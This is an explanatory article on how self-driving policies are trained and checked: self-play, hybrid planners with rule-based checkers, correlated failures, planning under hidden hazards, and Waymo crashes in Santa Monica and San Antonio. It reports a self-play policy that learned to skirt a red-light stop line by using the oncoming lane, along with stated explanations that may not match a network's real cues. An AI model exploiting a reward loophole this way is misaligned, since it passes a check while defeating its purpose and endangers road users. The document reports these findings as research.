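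In the GIGAFLOW test, the driving network averaged 17.5 years, or over 3 million kilometres, between incidents. The researchers compare this with a police-reported crash every 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, but the two figures measure very different things. The same network controlled everybody on the road in the test, with its weights set to put safety first and with less random disturbance than in training. Human drivers would also have few crashes if they were all equally cautious and drove the same way. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), published in the same month as the GIGAFLOW result, described the best driving agents trained by reinforcement learning as far below the human standard.

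Tests among other kinds of traffic are more informative. On the benchmark built from Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed the rest to scenes that began with a collision or to simulated drivers that swerved into the car. That is impressive if the judgements are right, though the researchers were assessing their own policy. They also acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and largely left out perception.

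### What self-play fails to teach

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it in a real car. Their better network scored 29 out of 100 on a benchmark where GIGAFLOW scored 93. Their network was a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500, so scale may explain most of the gap, though some of the network's faults came from the rewards.

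The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to drive round it using the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation.

The researchers did not reward the policy for yielding at stop lines or to pedestrians. In 63 tests, they put one car on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, on course to collide. No pair collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way, even though it had priority. At crossings, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove in front of them in 15% of the tests, which would make a human candidate fail a driving test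 even if nobody got hurt.

Giving way on the main road works well enough when every car follows the same custom, but among human drivers it would confuse the driver behind and perhaps the one on the side road. *SPACeR* (2025) says more generally that policies trained to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that adding a little human driving data to self-play reduced collisions in simulated tests. A policy trained by self-play on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of scenes. The rate fell to 16.8% when the policy also imitated 30 minutes of human driving, but only to 21.8% with three hours. Self-play on 10,000 maps with no human data lowered it to 3.2%, a larger improvement than human data gave.

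Using human data also reintroduces human habits. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that adding an imitation penalty to self-play ties the policy to the drivers in the recordings. A penalty that pulls the policy towards their signalling and lane discipline will also pull it towards their following distances.

### Moving to a new city

A driving policy that learns by imitation in one city can fail badly in another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by behavioural cloning in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The policy reached its goal within the nine-second test only 42% of the time.

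The NOMAD method needs a lane map of the new city and rough figures for speed limits and traffic density. It places cars on the map at random, gives them goals, and trains the Boston policy by having copies of it drive the cars among each other. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty grows as the policy's behaviour moves away from that of the original Boston policy, so it changes mainly where the new streets require it.

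After this practice, the policy reached its goal in 87% to 94% of tests, depending on which saved version the researchers used. A policy trained by behavioural cloning on 3,200 scenes from Singapore itself did so in only 55%. Most of the gain came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36% of tests to 0.9%, and those involving a collision from 3.9% to 0.7%.

The paper's title is accurate about Singapore, but the method still starts from human demonstrations in Boston. Without them, policies trained by self-play alone reached their goals almost every time but drove less like humans. The researchers measured this with a realism score, which rises the more closely the simulated driving resembles local recordings. The score does not measure careful driving, because a policy could lose points for leaving longer gaps than local drivers do.

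The success rate has a similar limit. Recorded human driving, converted into the simulator's movements, reached the goal in 88% of tests, fewer than the best NOMAD versions. This does not show that those versions drive better than people, because the measure rewards a car for reaching the goal in time. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the policy is ready for real roads. They add that maps can leave out kerbside parking, which gives the policy little practice at passing a parked van.

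### From camera images to movement

The policies described so far receive objects and lanes that other software has already identified. An end-to-end policy, such as Tesla's, works from the sensor readings themselves. This is appealing because a camera image can contain things that perception software would leave off its list of objects, such as a child's feet showing beneath the van. Bansal and colleagues describe an early example, ALVINN, a small network from 1989 that followed a road using camera and laser data.

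Policies that drive from camera images are harder to train. Engineers can easily shift a box on an overhead diagram by half a metre, but they would have to redraw a whole camera image to match. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses this with Gigapixel, a fast simulator that draws the road from the driver's point of view for many cars at once. The paper uses the other remedy for compounding errors, in which an expert corrects the learner, instead of trial and error with rewards. This takes less practice, which matters because the networks are large and images are slow to process.

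Engineers usually build a vision-language-action model by taking a network trained on images and text and training it further to output movements. They hope its general knowledge will fill gaps in the driving data. For example, a network that has learned from the web what a traffic warden looks like may need fewer driving examples to recognise one outside a school.

Some end-to-end systems already drive on public roads. Wayve, a British developer, reported in 2025 on drives in 500 cities. Wang and colleagues take Wayve's result as evidence that a large model can drive in unfamiliar cities that resemble those in its training data. That is an achievement, but driving carefully in those cities is a higher standard. A company's record on the road usually doesn't show how much the training method contributed, because the record also depends on the fleet's sensors, the choice of streets and any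 rules that check the network's plans. The detailed comparisons of training methods, including all the failure rates given here for Waymo's combined method, GIGAFLOW and NOMAD, come from simulation.

### When the stated reason is not the cause

Some vision-language-action models can describe what they are doing, such as "slowing for the stop sign". The description may be true of the scene without being the reason the car slowed. A network trained on movements paired with written explanations can learn to produce both correctly while using different clues for each.

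ChauffeurNet received the car's own recent path as input. A human who is about to stop at a sign has usually begun to brake, so the network could learn to keep slowing whenever the car was already slowing, and ignore the sign. It would then stop in all the right places on recordings, but drive through stop signs when it controlled the car, because nobody would have begun to brake. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues hid the recent path in half of the training examples. In 20 simulated scenes, each run with and without the stop sign, the car behaved correctly.

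The Tartu researchers ran the same kind of test and got the opposite result. When they hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one of the 63 scenes. A passenger who felt the car slow at a stop line would have said it slowed because of the line, and a model trained on passengers' explanations would have produced the same explanation.

Tests like these are better evidence of what caused a movement than any sentence the model produces. If the model writes the sentence before choosing a movement, an engineer can also edit the sentence and see whether the movement changes. But each test covers one clue in a limited set of scenes, and the network may react to how odd an edited scene looks rather than to the change in the clue.

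### Rare events

Suppose, for illustration, that a child runs out from behind a parked vehicle once in every 500,000 miles of city driving. Recordings of 100,000 miles have about an 82% chance of containing no such case. If one does appear, it is a single scene among millions, so a network that learns nothing from it will have almost the same average penalty as one that does.

Giving hard scenes more weight in training can reduce failures in such scenes, but only up to a point. In Lu and colleagues' work, behavioural cloning failed in 9.7% of the hardest test scenes when trained on all the scenes, and in 5.8% when trained on only the hardest tenth. Failures rose to 7.7% when it was trained on only the hardest hundredth, presumably because 40,000 scenes were too few to learn from.

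Simulation can produce any number of emergencies, but only of the kinds that its designers or simulated road users create. In the Tartu simulator, the policy always receives the positions of nearby objects, even those behind a wall. Slowing down for a van that blocks the view therefore has no benefit during training. Sisask and colleagues say they will have to add hidden objects before the method can work in practice.

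Drivers trained in GIGAFLOW can't see everything around them, but the results leave doubt about whether they learn to slow down for hazards they can't yet see. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that 20% of the trained policy's infractions on one benchmark involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted off the pavement and did not react when the car tried to avoid them. They count these as a limitation of the benchmark and argue that preventing them would require "drastic overfitting". That may be fair for an adult who sprints out two metres ahead of the car, but a child who runs from behind a van does much the same thing, and a careful driver would already have slowed down.

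## Combining learned planners with rule-based checks

An engineer who doubts that a trained network will slow down for the school van can write a rule for the van and leave the rest of the driving to the network. A policy that combines learned parts with written rules is a hybrid, and engineers have four main ways to build one:

- a learned planner proposes a path, and a separate checker can reject it;
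- a rule-based planner chooses the path, using a network's predictions of what other road users will do;
- a rule-based planner draws the path, and a network corrects it;
- a main system drives, and a simpler backup takes over if something goes wrong.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the backup in BMW's Personal Pilot L3. The main channel plans with combined data from all the sensors, while the car also calculates safety limits from individual sensor channels. If the car breaks two or more of those limits, it switches to a fallback path. Other backups start only when the main system reports a fault. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) includes one that stays idle until the main system detects a hardware failure in itself, so it covers a dead processor but not a network that misreads a scene while the hardware is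 working.

### From proposal to replacement

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, ran the rule-based planner PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive*, a learned planner with some added rules, under one checker.

In one simulated scene, the car is about to cross a junction when another vehicle turns left in front of it. Both planners propose a path that continues across the junction. The checker assumes that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction, and looks for any collision in the next two seconds that would be the car's fault. It finds one on each path and rejects both paths. The car then brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared and passes behind the other vehicle. With the checker switched off, the car carries on and hits the other vehicle.

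If only one proposal fails, the car follows the other. If both pass, the software scores them, giving the most weight to time to collision, and picks the better one.

Across 1,118 test scenarios, the car had 40 at-fault collisions without the checker and 16 with it. The checker did about as well with a single planner (15 collisions with FlowDrive* and 17 with PDM-Closed), so adding a second planner did not noticeably reduce collisions. Each planner also has a weaker check of its own, which works only below 11 mph and brakes half as hard. With that check alone, the car had 25 collisions with either planner.

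An older system, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), has a gentler fallback than emergency braking. It combines a planner trained on 300 hours of expert driving with a rule-based layer that tests each path. The car must be physically able to follow the path without running a red light or stop sign, violating right of way, leaving the road, or coming too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If a path fails, the layer generates alternatives that hold the car's speed, keep its distance or stop, discards any that fail the same tests, and picks the one closest to the rejected path.

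In simulation, this cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, counting any pass within 5 centimetres of anything as a collision. That is still one every 217 miles, too many for a careful driver. Harsh braking also fell, from 313 events to 24, so a checker doesn't have to make the ride rougher. But the number of times the car was much slower than the human had been rose from 214 to 277. The team also drove the system in downtown San Francisco.

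### What a checker can guarantee

A checker can guarantee that every path it accepts has passed certain tests, given the software's picture of the scene. In Mosaic, an accepted path has no at-fault collision in the next two seconds if everyone else holds their speed and direction. The emergency stop doesn't have to pass, because the car has no other fallback.

The distance the car covers in two seconds also has to be long enough to stop in. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the car first reacts to a stationary lorry when it is 2*v* metres away. Braking at a rate *b* takes *v*²/2*b* metres, so the car stops in time only if *v* is below 4*b*. At 8 metres per second squared, that allows speeds up to about 72 mph. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit is about 36 mph. Le Large and colleagues deliberately kept their check simple, and a production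 version could look further ahead.

A longer horizon doesn't help if the checker makes the same mistakes as the planner. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, a checker that uses the same list of objects will treat the path as clear. Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions and attributed four to the simple forecast and noisy detections, which affect every planner used with that checker. They attributed the other 12 to faults in the benchmark, though they were reviewing their own system.

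The checker may also have no rule for the situation. Mosaic's check covers only collisions and leaves wrong-way driving to the scoring step. SafetyNet's check covers more of the traffic code, but its list omits a police officer's hand signals. A path into an empty, coned-off lane could pass both checks if the software treats the lane as open road.

The checker's replacement manoeuvre can be dangerous too. Suppose the checker raises a false alarm at 30 mph and the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A driver 15 metres behind who takes 1.6 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard, hits the car at about 23 mph. Insurers would probably blame the driver behind, but a careful human in front would not have stopped.

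*The Safety Shell* (2023) found this kind of abruptness in simulated tests of a checker based on RSS, the following-distance model. When the checker intervened, the car had to brake at 8 metres per second squared, and it couldn't keep going in any test where an object stayed in front of it. A design with three channels, each able to take over, needed to brake that hard in only one test at higher speeds.

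The false alarm rate depends partly on how many sensors have to agree. If any one of three sensors can trigger the brakes, unnecessary braking triples, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. BMW's requirement of two violations avoids most of this, but the car won't switch to its fallback if only one sensor channel detects the danger.

### Why two safeguards can fail together

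If two components each fail in one case out of 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail together in one case out of 100 million (0.0001 × 0.0001).

If a tenth of each component's failures have a shared cause, such as a pedestrian whom the perception software missed, that cause alone makes both fail in one case out of 100,000. The remaining failures coincide by chance in only about eight cases per billion, so the total is about one in 100,000, a thousand times the figure for independent failures.

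More generally, if each component fails with probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is *r*,

probability that both fail = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the second term in the example is a thousand times the first. Making the unshared failures ten times rarer would change the total by less than 0.1%, while halving the shared ones would roughly halve it. An engineer who already has a good planner and a good checker should therefore work next on the causes of failure they share.

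Mosaic reports that PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive* in 0.37%. If those failures were independent, both planners would have failed together in about 3 of the 166,806 steps. They failed together in 197, about 70 times as many. PDM-Closed failed in roughly a third of the steps where FlowDrive* did. These failures are rejected proposals, not crashes, and the comparison is between two planners, not between a planner and its checker. But the failures overlapped this much even though the planners have very different designs, presumably because some scenes are hard for any planner. The same forecast was also used to judge both, so one bad forecast could reject two good paths.

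Some published safety arguments multiply the failure rates of separate systems. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers two sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours. It treats the failures as independent and calculates that both systems would fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times better than its target of once in 10 million. If a tenth of the failures were shared, both would fail together once in 100,000 hours, which misses the target by a factor of 100.

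Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye are more careful, because they allow for failures that coincide more often than independence predicts. They combine three sensing subsystems by majority vote and bound the chance of a dangerous miss at 3*cp*², where *p* is each subsystem's chance of a miss and *c* accounts for the coinciding failures. If *p* is one in 10,000, the bound is 3 in 100 million when *c* is 1, and 3 in 100,000 when *c* is 1,000. They expect the subsystems to be approximately independent because different teams could build each one around a different technology. That is a good reason to expect a lower *c*, but heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar at the same time, so somebody still has to measure *c*.

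### What developers say about their own systems

Mobileye, Waymo and NVIDIA each publish accounts of their designs, but they have products to promote, and their accounts describe the structure of the designs better than their performance.

Mobileye's design has a Primary that proposes a path, a Guardian that checks whether the path is valid, and a Fallback that supplies another if it isn't. Mobileye points out that a majority vote can't settle many driving choices, because three systems might propose turning left, turning right and going straight on. In its design, a bad path requires two failures. Either the Primary proposes a bad path and the Guardian accepts it, or an error by the Primary or the Guardian triggers the Fallback, which then errs too.

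In a slide presentation, Mobileye gives a theorem for this arrangement. If each component fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combined error is of order ε². The theorem is sound, but independence is hard to establish on a road.

Mobileye also says, in its account of what it calls compound AI, that it prefers separate components for sensing, planning and acting to one large network. In January 2026 its chief executive announced a further layer for slower reasoning about context, above the software that makes immediate driving decisions (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*).

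Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar division between a fast component, which fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a slower vision-language model, which interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, the slower model can prompt the car to turn round. A third component, the World Decoder, uses the output of both to predict other people's movements and generate the car's path. A separate layer then verifies the path.

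Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this validation layer as an independent "hard backstop" that checks each path against physical limits and traffic law. It also calls the layer "AI-based", so Waymo's design isn't simply a learned planner checked by written rules. According to the 2025 account, the World Decoder produces both the paths and signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, a decoder error could affect both a path and the check on it, making the layer less independent than Waymo's description suggests. Neither account reports how often the layer rejects a path or how often the planner and the layer fail together.

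In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software argues that competitors who rely on a single end-to-end system take on extra risk, because even the best AI models "still hallucinate". This is a fair argument for having a checker, but an AI-based checker could hallucinate too.

In a safety report, NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to other developers, claims that its computing hardware, sensors and software are diverse and redundant. Diversity is the right aim if shared failures are the main problem, but this general claim doesn't show how much the failures still overlap.

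### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

Researchers have compared the approaches directly on the planning benchmark nuPlan, which scores planners in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, the planner predicts the car's path over the next eight seconds of a recorded drive and scores well if its prediction is close to what the human driver did. The prediction has no effect on what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner drives a simulated car. Its score depends on collisions, progress, comfort and similar measures, and an at-fault collision usually reduces it to zero.

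Closed-loop traffic can either replay its recorded movements or react to the car. (The terms vary. Waymo uses "open-loop" for simulation in which the surrounding traffic replays a recording and ignores the car.)

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, the 2023 study by Dauner and colleagues, scored several planners out of 100 on a set of scenarios called Val14:

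| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open got the best open-loop score. It is a small network that receives the centre line of the route and the car's recent movement but nothing about other traffic. It can predict a human's path well because people mostly follow their lane. But when it drives the car, its errors build up until the car leaves the road.

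PDM-Hybrid adds a learned network to the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, but the network corrects only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's steering and speed controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it would under PDM-Closed. When the researchers let the network correct the whole path, the planner's score in traffic that reacts to the car fell from 92 to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won that year's nuPlan challenge, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores, even though the learned part did not improve the driving.

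All the planners received perfect object positions and detailed maps. The study added to ChauffeurNet's evidence against judging planners by open-loop scores, but it did not show how well rules would work with less accurate perception or in more unusual situations.

### Harder tests

Another benchmark, interPlan, adds obstacles, jaywalkers and lane changes to nuPlan scenes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), PDM-Closed still came first but scored only 42. It did worse with jaywalkers than the simple Intelligent Driver Model it is built on, and in one scene it avoided pedestrians by swerving around them at high speed. This counts as an avoided collision in the score, although few examiners would consider it careful driving.

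Newer planners have since raised the scores. The table combines results from Le Large and colleagues with those of Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*:

| Driver | Type | Val14, reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 41 |
| RAD | Mainly rules | – | 72 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85 | 37 |
| LAD | Learned | – | 40 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | 94 | – |
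| FlowDrive* | Hybrid | 93 | 44 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94 | 54 |
| RAD-LAD | Hybrid | – | 74 |
| Recorded human | – | 80 | 15 |

The recorded human scores badly because a recording can't respond when other cars behave differently or a new obstacle appears. A planner that scores above 80 has therefore beaten a replay, which doesn't show how it compares with a careful human who can react to what is on the road.

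RAD extends PDM-Closed so that it can change lanes, replan its route at every step and briefly relax some rules when the road is blocked. It also considers paths taken from recorded human driving, so it isn't purely rule-based. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard scenarios needed better manoeuvring more than better understanding, and the rise in score from about 42 to 72 supports this. Combining RAD with LAD, a learned planner built on a language model, adds only two points.

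Mosaic scores ten points higher than the better of its two planners on interPlan. But it gains nothing in construction zones, where both planners and the combination score about 18, because choosing between two planners can't help much when both do badly.

The learned traffic in *nuPlan-R* reversed the ranking on a set of scenarios called Test14-Hard. PDM-Closed fell from 75 to 67, while the learned Diffusion Planner rose from 69 to 76. The set is somewhat unfair to PDM-Closed because its designers chose scenarios that PDM-Closed handled badly, but that can't explain the change in scores, since the scenarios stayed the same and only the traffic changed.

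Most of these tests give the planner accurate object positions. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) instead used the output of a real perception network. It replaced only the learned planner in UniAD, an end-to-end model, with each of 16 textbook planners. These planners received UniAD's detected objects and forecasts and drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images. Nine scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner.

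UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look can't tell how many of those crashes came from perception errors because he didn't repeat the runs with the true object positions. The textbook planner did much better with stationary cars, hitting them in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner hit them in 31. It did no better with cars that steered towards it, because UniAD didn't forecast the turn.

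This result doesn't show that rules beat learning in general. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, and HUGSIM doesn't penalise a car for using the oncoming lane. Look also lists CaRL's published Val14 scores, which are slightly below PDM-Closed's, so CaRL's reported win doesn't extend to that set.

### What the comparisons support

The evidence is strongest for adding a checker, which reduced collisions in both SafetyNet and Mosaic, and for two very different planners in Mosaic. How much a checker would help on real roads is unknown, because that depends on how many dangerous paths it could detect using the car's perception and forecasts.

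Rule-based planners are still competitive as the main planner when engineers have supplied the manoeuvres a situation needs. Learned planners seem better suited to traffic that behaves like people, and GIGAFLOW nearly matches the best hybrid on Val14. The case for blending two planners is weaker. It rests largely on the results of Le Large and colleagues on only 80 interPlan scenarios, and the one learned correction tested here either left the driving unchanged or made it much worse.

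These closed-loop scores all reward progress, and none directly rewards slowing down for a hazard the sensors can't yet detect, so a planner could rank first on every one and still pass the school van at 30 mph.

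## Driving carefully when something is hidden or unclear

A driving policy can slow down for a child its sensors haven't detected only if it accounts for the possibility that she is there. Engineers usually do this by listing the possible states of the road and giving each a probability. The set of probabilities is called a *belief*, and the software updates it with Bayes' rule as sensor readings come in.

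Suppose a child is standing behind one in 50 of the vans parked on the school street, so the probability of a child behind this van starts at 2%. A camera can see under the van, and its software detects a child's feet 60% of the time when a child is there and mistakes a shadow for feet 1% of the time when nobody is. The probability of a true detection is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 and that of a false one is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, so a detection raises the probability of a child to 0.012/(0.012 + 0.0098), or about 55%. No detection lowers it to about 0.8%. A planner that works only from a list of detected objects would instead use 100% after a detection and zero without one.

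A simpler method is to assume there is a pedestrian at the edge of every hidden area and plan as if she might come out. It works better if the car also uses what its sensors recorded moments earlier. If they showed that the pavement behind a van was empty one second ago, a child who runs at 3 metres per second can't have got more than 3 metres into it since. Other drivers' behaviour is also evidence. If the car ahead brakes beside the van for no visible reason, its driver may be able to see something the automated car can't.

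### Why exact solutions are too slow

Textbooks call the general problem a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of possible states (child or no child), actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each sensor reading in each state, and a reward for each outcome. A solution gives, for each possible belief about the current state, the action with the highest expected total reward.

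This approach accounts for the value of a better view. Moving out half a metre before reaching a van earns no reward in itself, but it gives the sensors a better angle, which improves the car's next decision.

The calculation grows very quickly. Ten road users with three possible intentions each make 59,049 combinations, and the belief needs a probability for each. Suppose the car also chooses among five actions every half-second and can get four different sensor readings after each action. That makes 20 branches per step and about ten trillion after five seconds. A computer that checked a million branches a second would need about four months, but the car has only a fraction of a second. A faster computer helps little, because each further half-second multiplies the work by 20. Theorists have proved that even the version with a fixed time limit is PSPACE-complete, which makes a fast general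 method very unlikely.

Real planners therefore use approximations, which can remove the caution. A planner might sample 100 possible versions of the scene. If the chance of a child is one in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the samples includes a child, and the planner will treat the road as clear. Engineers can fix this by sampling dangerous versions more often and giving each less weight. Another shortcut assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. A car that plans this way never moves out for a better view, because it assumes it will learn what is hidden without doing so.

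### How fast to drive past a blocked view

An old rule for human drivers is to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. Suppose a car can see 10 metres of road and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it responds in 0.5 seconds, it can travel at up to about 32 km/h (20 mph) and still stop within that distance. If it needs one second to respond, its maximum speed falls to about 24 km/h (15 mph).

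These figures assume a dry, level road, immediate detection, full braking as soon as the response time ends, and a stationary obstacle. If a wet road halves the car's braking, the faster-reacting car also has to slow to about 24 km/h. If the obstacle is an oncoming car on a single-track lane, each car has only 5 metres to stop, and the safe speed falls to about 20 km/h.

A child hidden behind a van is a harder case, because she may step out when the car is much closer than 10 metres. To stop within one metre, the car would have to travel at about 6 km/h, roughly walking pace. It would have to hold that speed past every parked vehicle and every person near the kerb, so a 400-metre street lined with parked cars would take about four minutes. Even with a green light, a car that had to be safe against a driver running the red could never enter a junction with a hidden side road. Even a stationary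 car isn't safe from an oncoming driver who swerves. Guarding against every worst case would therefore halt traffic. A rule for hidden areas has to assume limits on what other people will do, as the following-distance rule in RSS does.

Using probabilities lets the car compromise between crawling past the van and ignoring it. Suppose a child runs out at 3 metres per second and doesn't stop. The car hits her if it is too close to stop but too far away to have passed before she reaches its path. The table shows how long the car spends in that range, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

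| Speed | Space between car and van | Time at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 32 km/h | 1.5 m | 0.63 s |
| 24 km/h | 1.5 m | 0.48 s |
| 32 km/h | 2.5 m | 0.35 s |
| 24 km/h | 2.5 m | 0.20 s |

If she is equally likely to run out at any moment, slowing down and moving out together cut the chance of hitting her by about two-thirds. The table does not include the chance that she runs into the side of the car. Moving out helps more than slowing in this example, but it needs an empty oncoming lane. Slowing also makes any collision less severe.

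### Caps on risk and plans that branch

A designer who accepts that some risk will remain can cap it by allowing only paths whose probability of collision is below a set limit. This limit applies to each decision, so it isn't a crash rate. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each decision carried a one-in-a-million risk of collision, and the risks were independent, the car would crash about once every 28 hours. Successive plans share much of the same risk, so the actual crash rate would be lower. A simple cap also treats a bump at 5 mph and a collision at 30 mph as equally bad, so a careful policy has to account for the likely injury as well.

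Contingency planning deals with uncertainty that will soon resolve. The planner computes one shared path for the next second or so, followed by a separate branch for each outcome, and chooses the shared path so that every branch remains possible.

For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 25 metres from a spot where a woman may step into the road. She will most likely stay on the pavement, and a car that plans only for that outcome keeps its speed. After one second it is 15 metres away and can stop only by braking hard. If it instead slows at 2 metres per second squared during that second, it is 16 metres away, travelling at 8 metres per second, and can still stop gently, at about 3 metres per second squared. If she stays on the pavement, the car has lost very little time by slowing.

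The plan depends on when the woman's intention becomes clear. If she hesitates for another second while the car holds 8 metres per second, the car will be 8 metres away and unable to stop in time, even with hard braking. The planner should keep slowing the car gradually until her intention is clear, even if that takes longer than it predicted.

### Whether the probabilities are right

All of this depends on the forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident, and engineers can correct this by dividing the log-odds of each forecast by a fixed number. They choose the number that makes the forecasts best fit drives they kept out of training. With a divisor of 2, a forecast of 95% becomes 81%.

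A system can be well calibrated on average and still make a dangerous error. Suppose 1,000 adults each have a 1% chance of stepping out and 100 children each have a 12% chance. About 22 of the 1,100 will step out, so a system that assigns everyone a 2% chance is calibrated, but it understates the risk from each child by a factor of six. Rare events are also hard to check. If the software estimates the chance of an event at one in 10,000, then 100,000 similar scenes should contain about ten such events, but chance alone could easily make the count six or fourteen.

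A network can be well calibrated on familiar roads but not on unfamiliar ones, so some systems also try to detect unfamiliar scenes. Besides comparing several networks, engineers can measure how far a network's internal representation of a scene lies from those it produced in training. They can also train another network to compress and rebuild scenes, and flag those it rebuilds badly. Both methods can flag harmless Christmas decorations and miss a coned-off lane that looks much like an open one.

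False alarms limit what the car can do with a warning. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but flags 1% of familiar scenes, fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. A car that stopped at every alarm would be dangerous, so most alarms should lead only to a lower speed or more space.

### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The most detailed official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

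The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The automated car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened a defect investigation, also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

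The car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Waymo also says its peer-reviewed model, presumably NIEON, predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, this difference implies that the modelled human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. A machine could plausibly brake that much sooner, and doing so probably spared the girl a worse injury.

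But "the same situation" includes an approach at 17 mph. A car still doing 6 mph when it hits somebody needs only about another half a metre to stop. If the car had held 15 mph for another 40 feet after the school zone ended, and she had appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped before it reached her. If the car took half a second to respond, a human who approached at 12 mph would also have stopped in time, even braking 0.3 seconds later than the car. In this case, a few miles per hour on the approach mattered as much as the car's faster reaction.

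In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and avoided the panic stop, or taken another route. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects more generally to companies that call a crash unavoidable without considering how such a driver would have handled the risk beforehand.

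A queue of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning is a strong sign that children may get out, and the public facts support Koopman's view. In Waymo's defence, 17 mph was well under the limit, and many parents drive past schools faster. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

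NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution", including in its speed. It asked how Waymo maps school zones and determines the speed limit in them, but the public copy of Waymo's reply has nothing under that question.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into flood water it had detected, unlike the hazard in Santa Monica, which was hidden until the last moment. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit that "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) names the city, which the report doesn't. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

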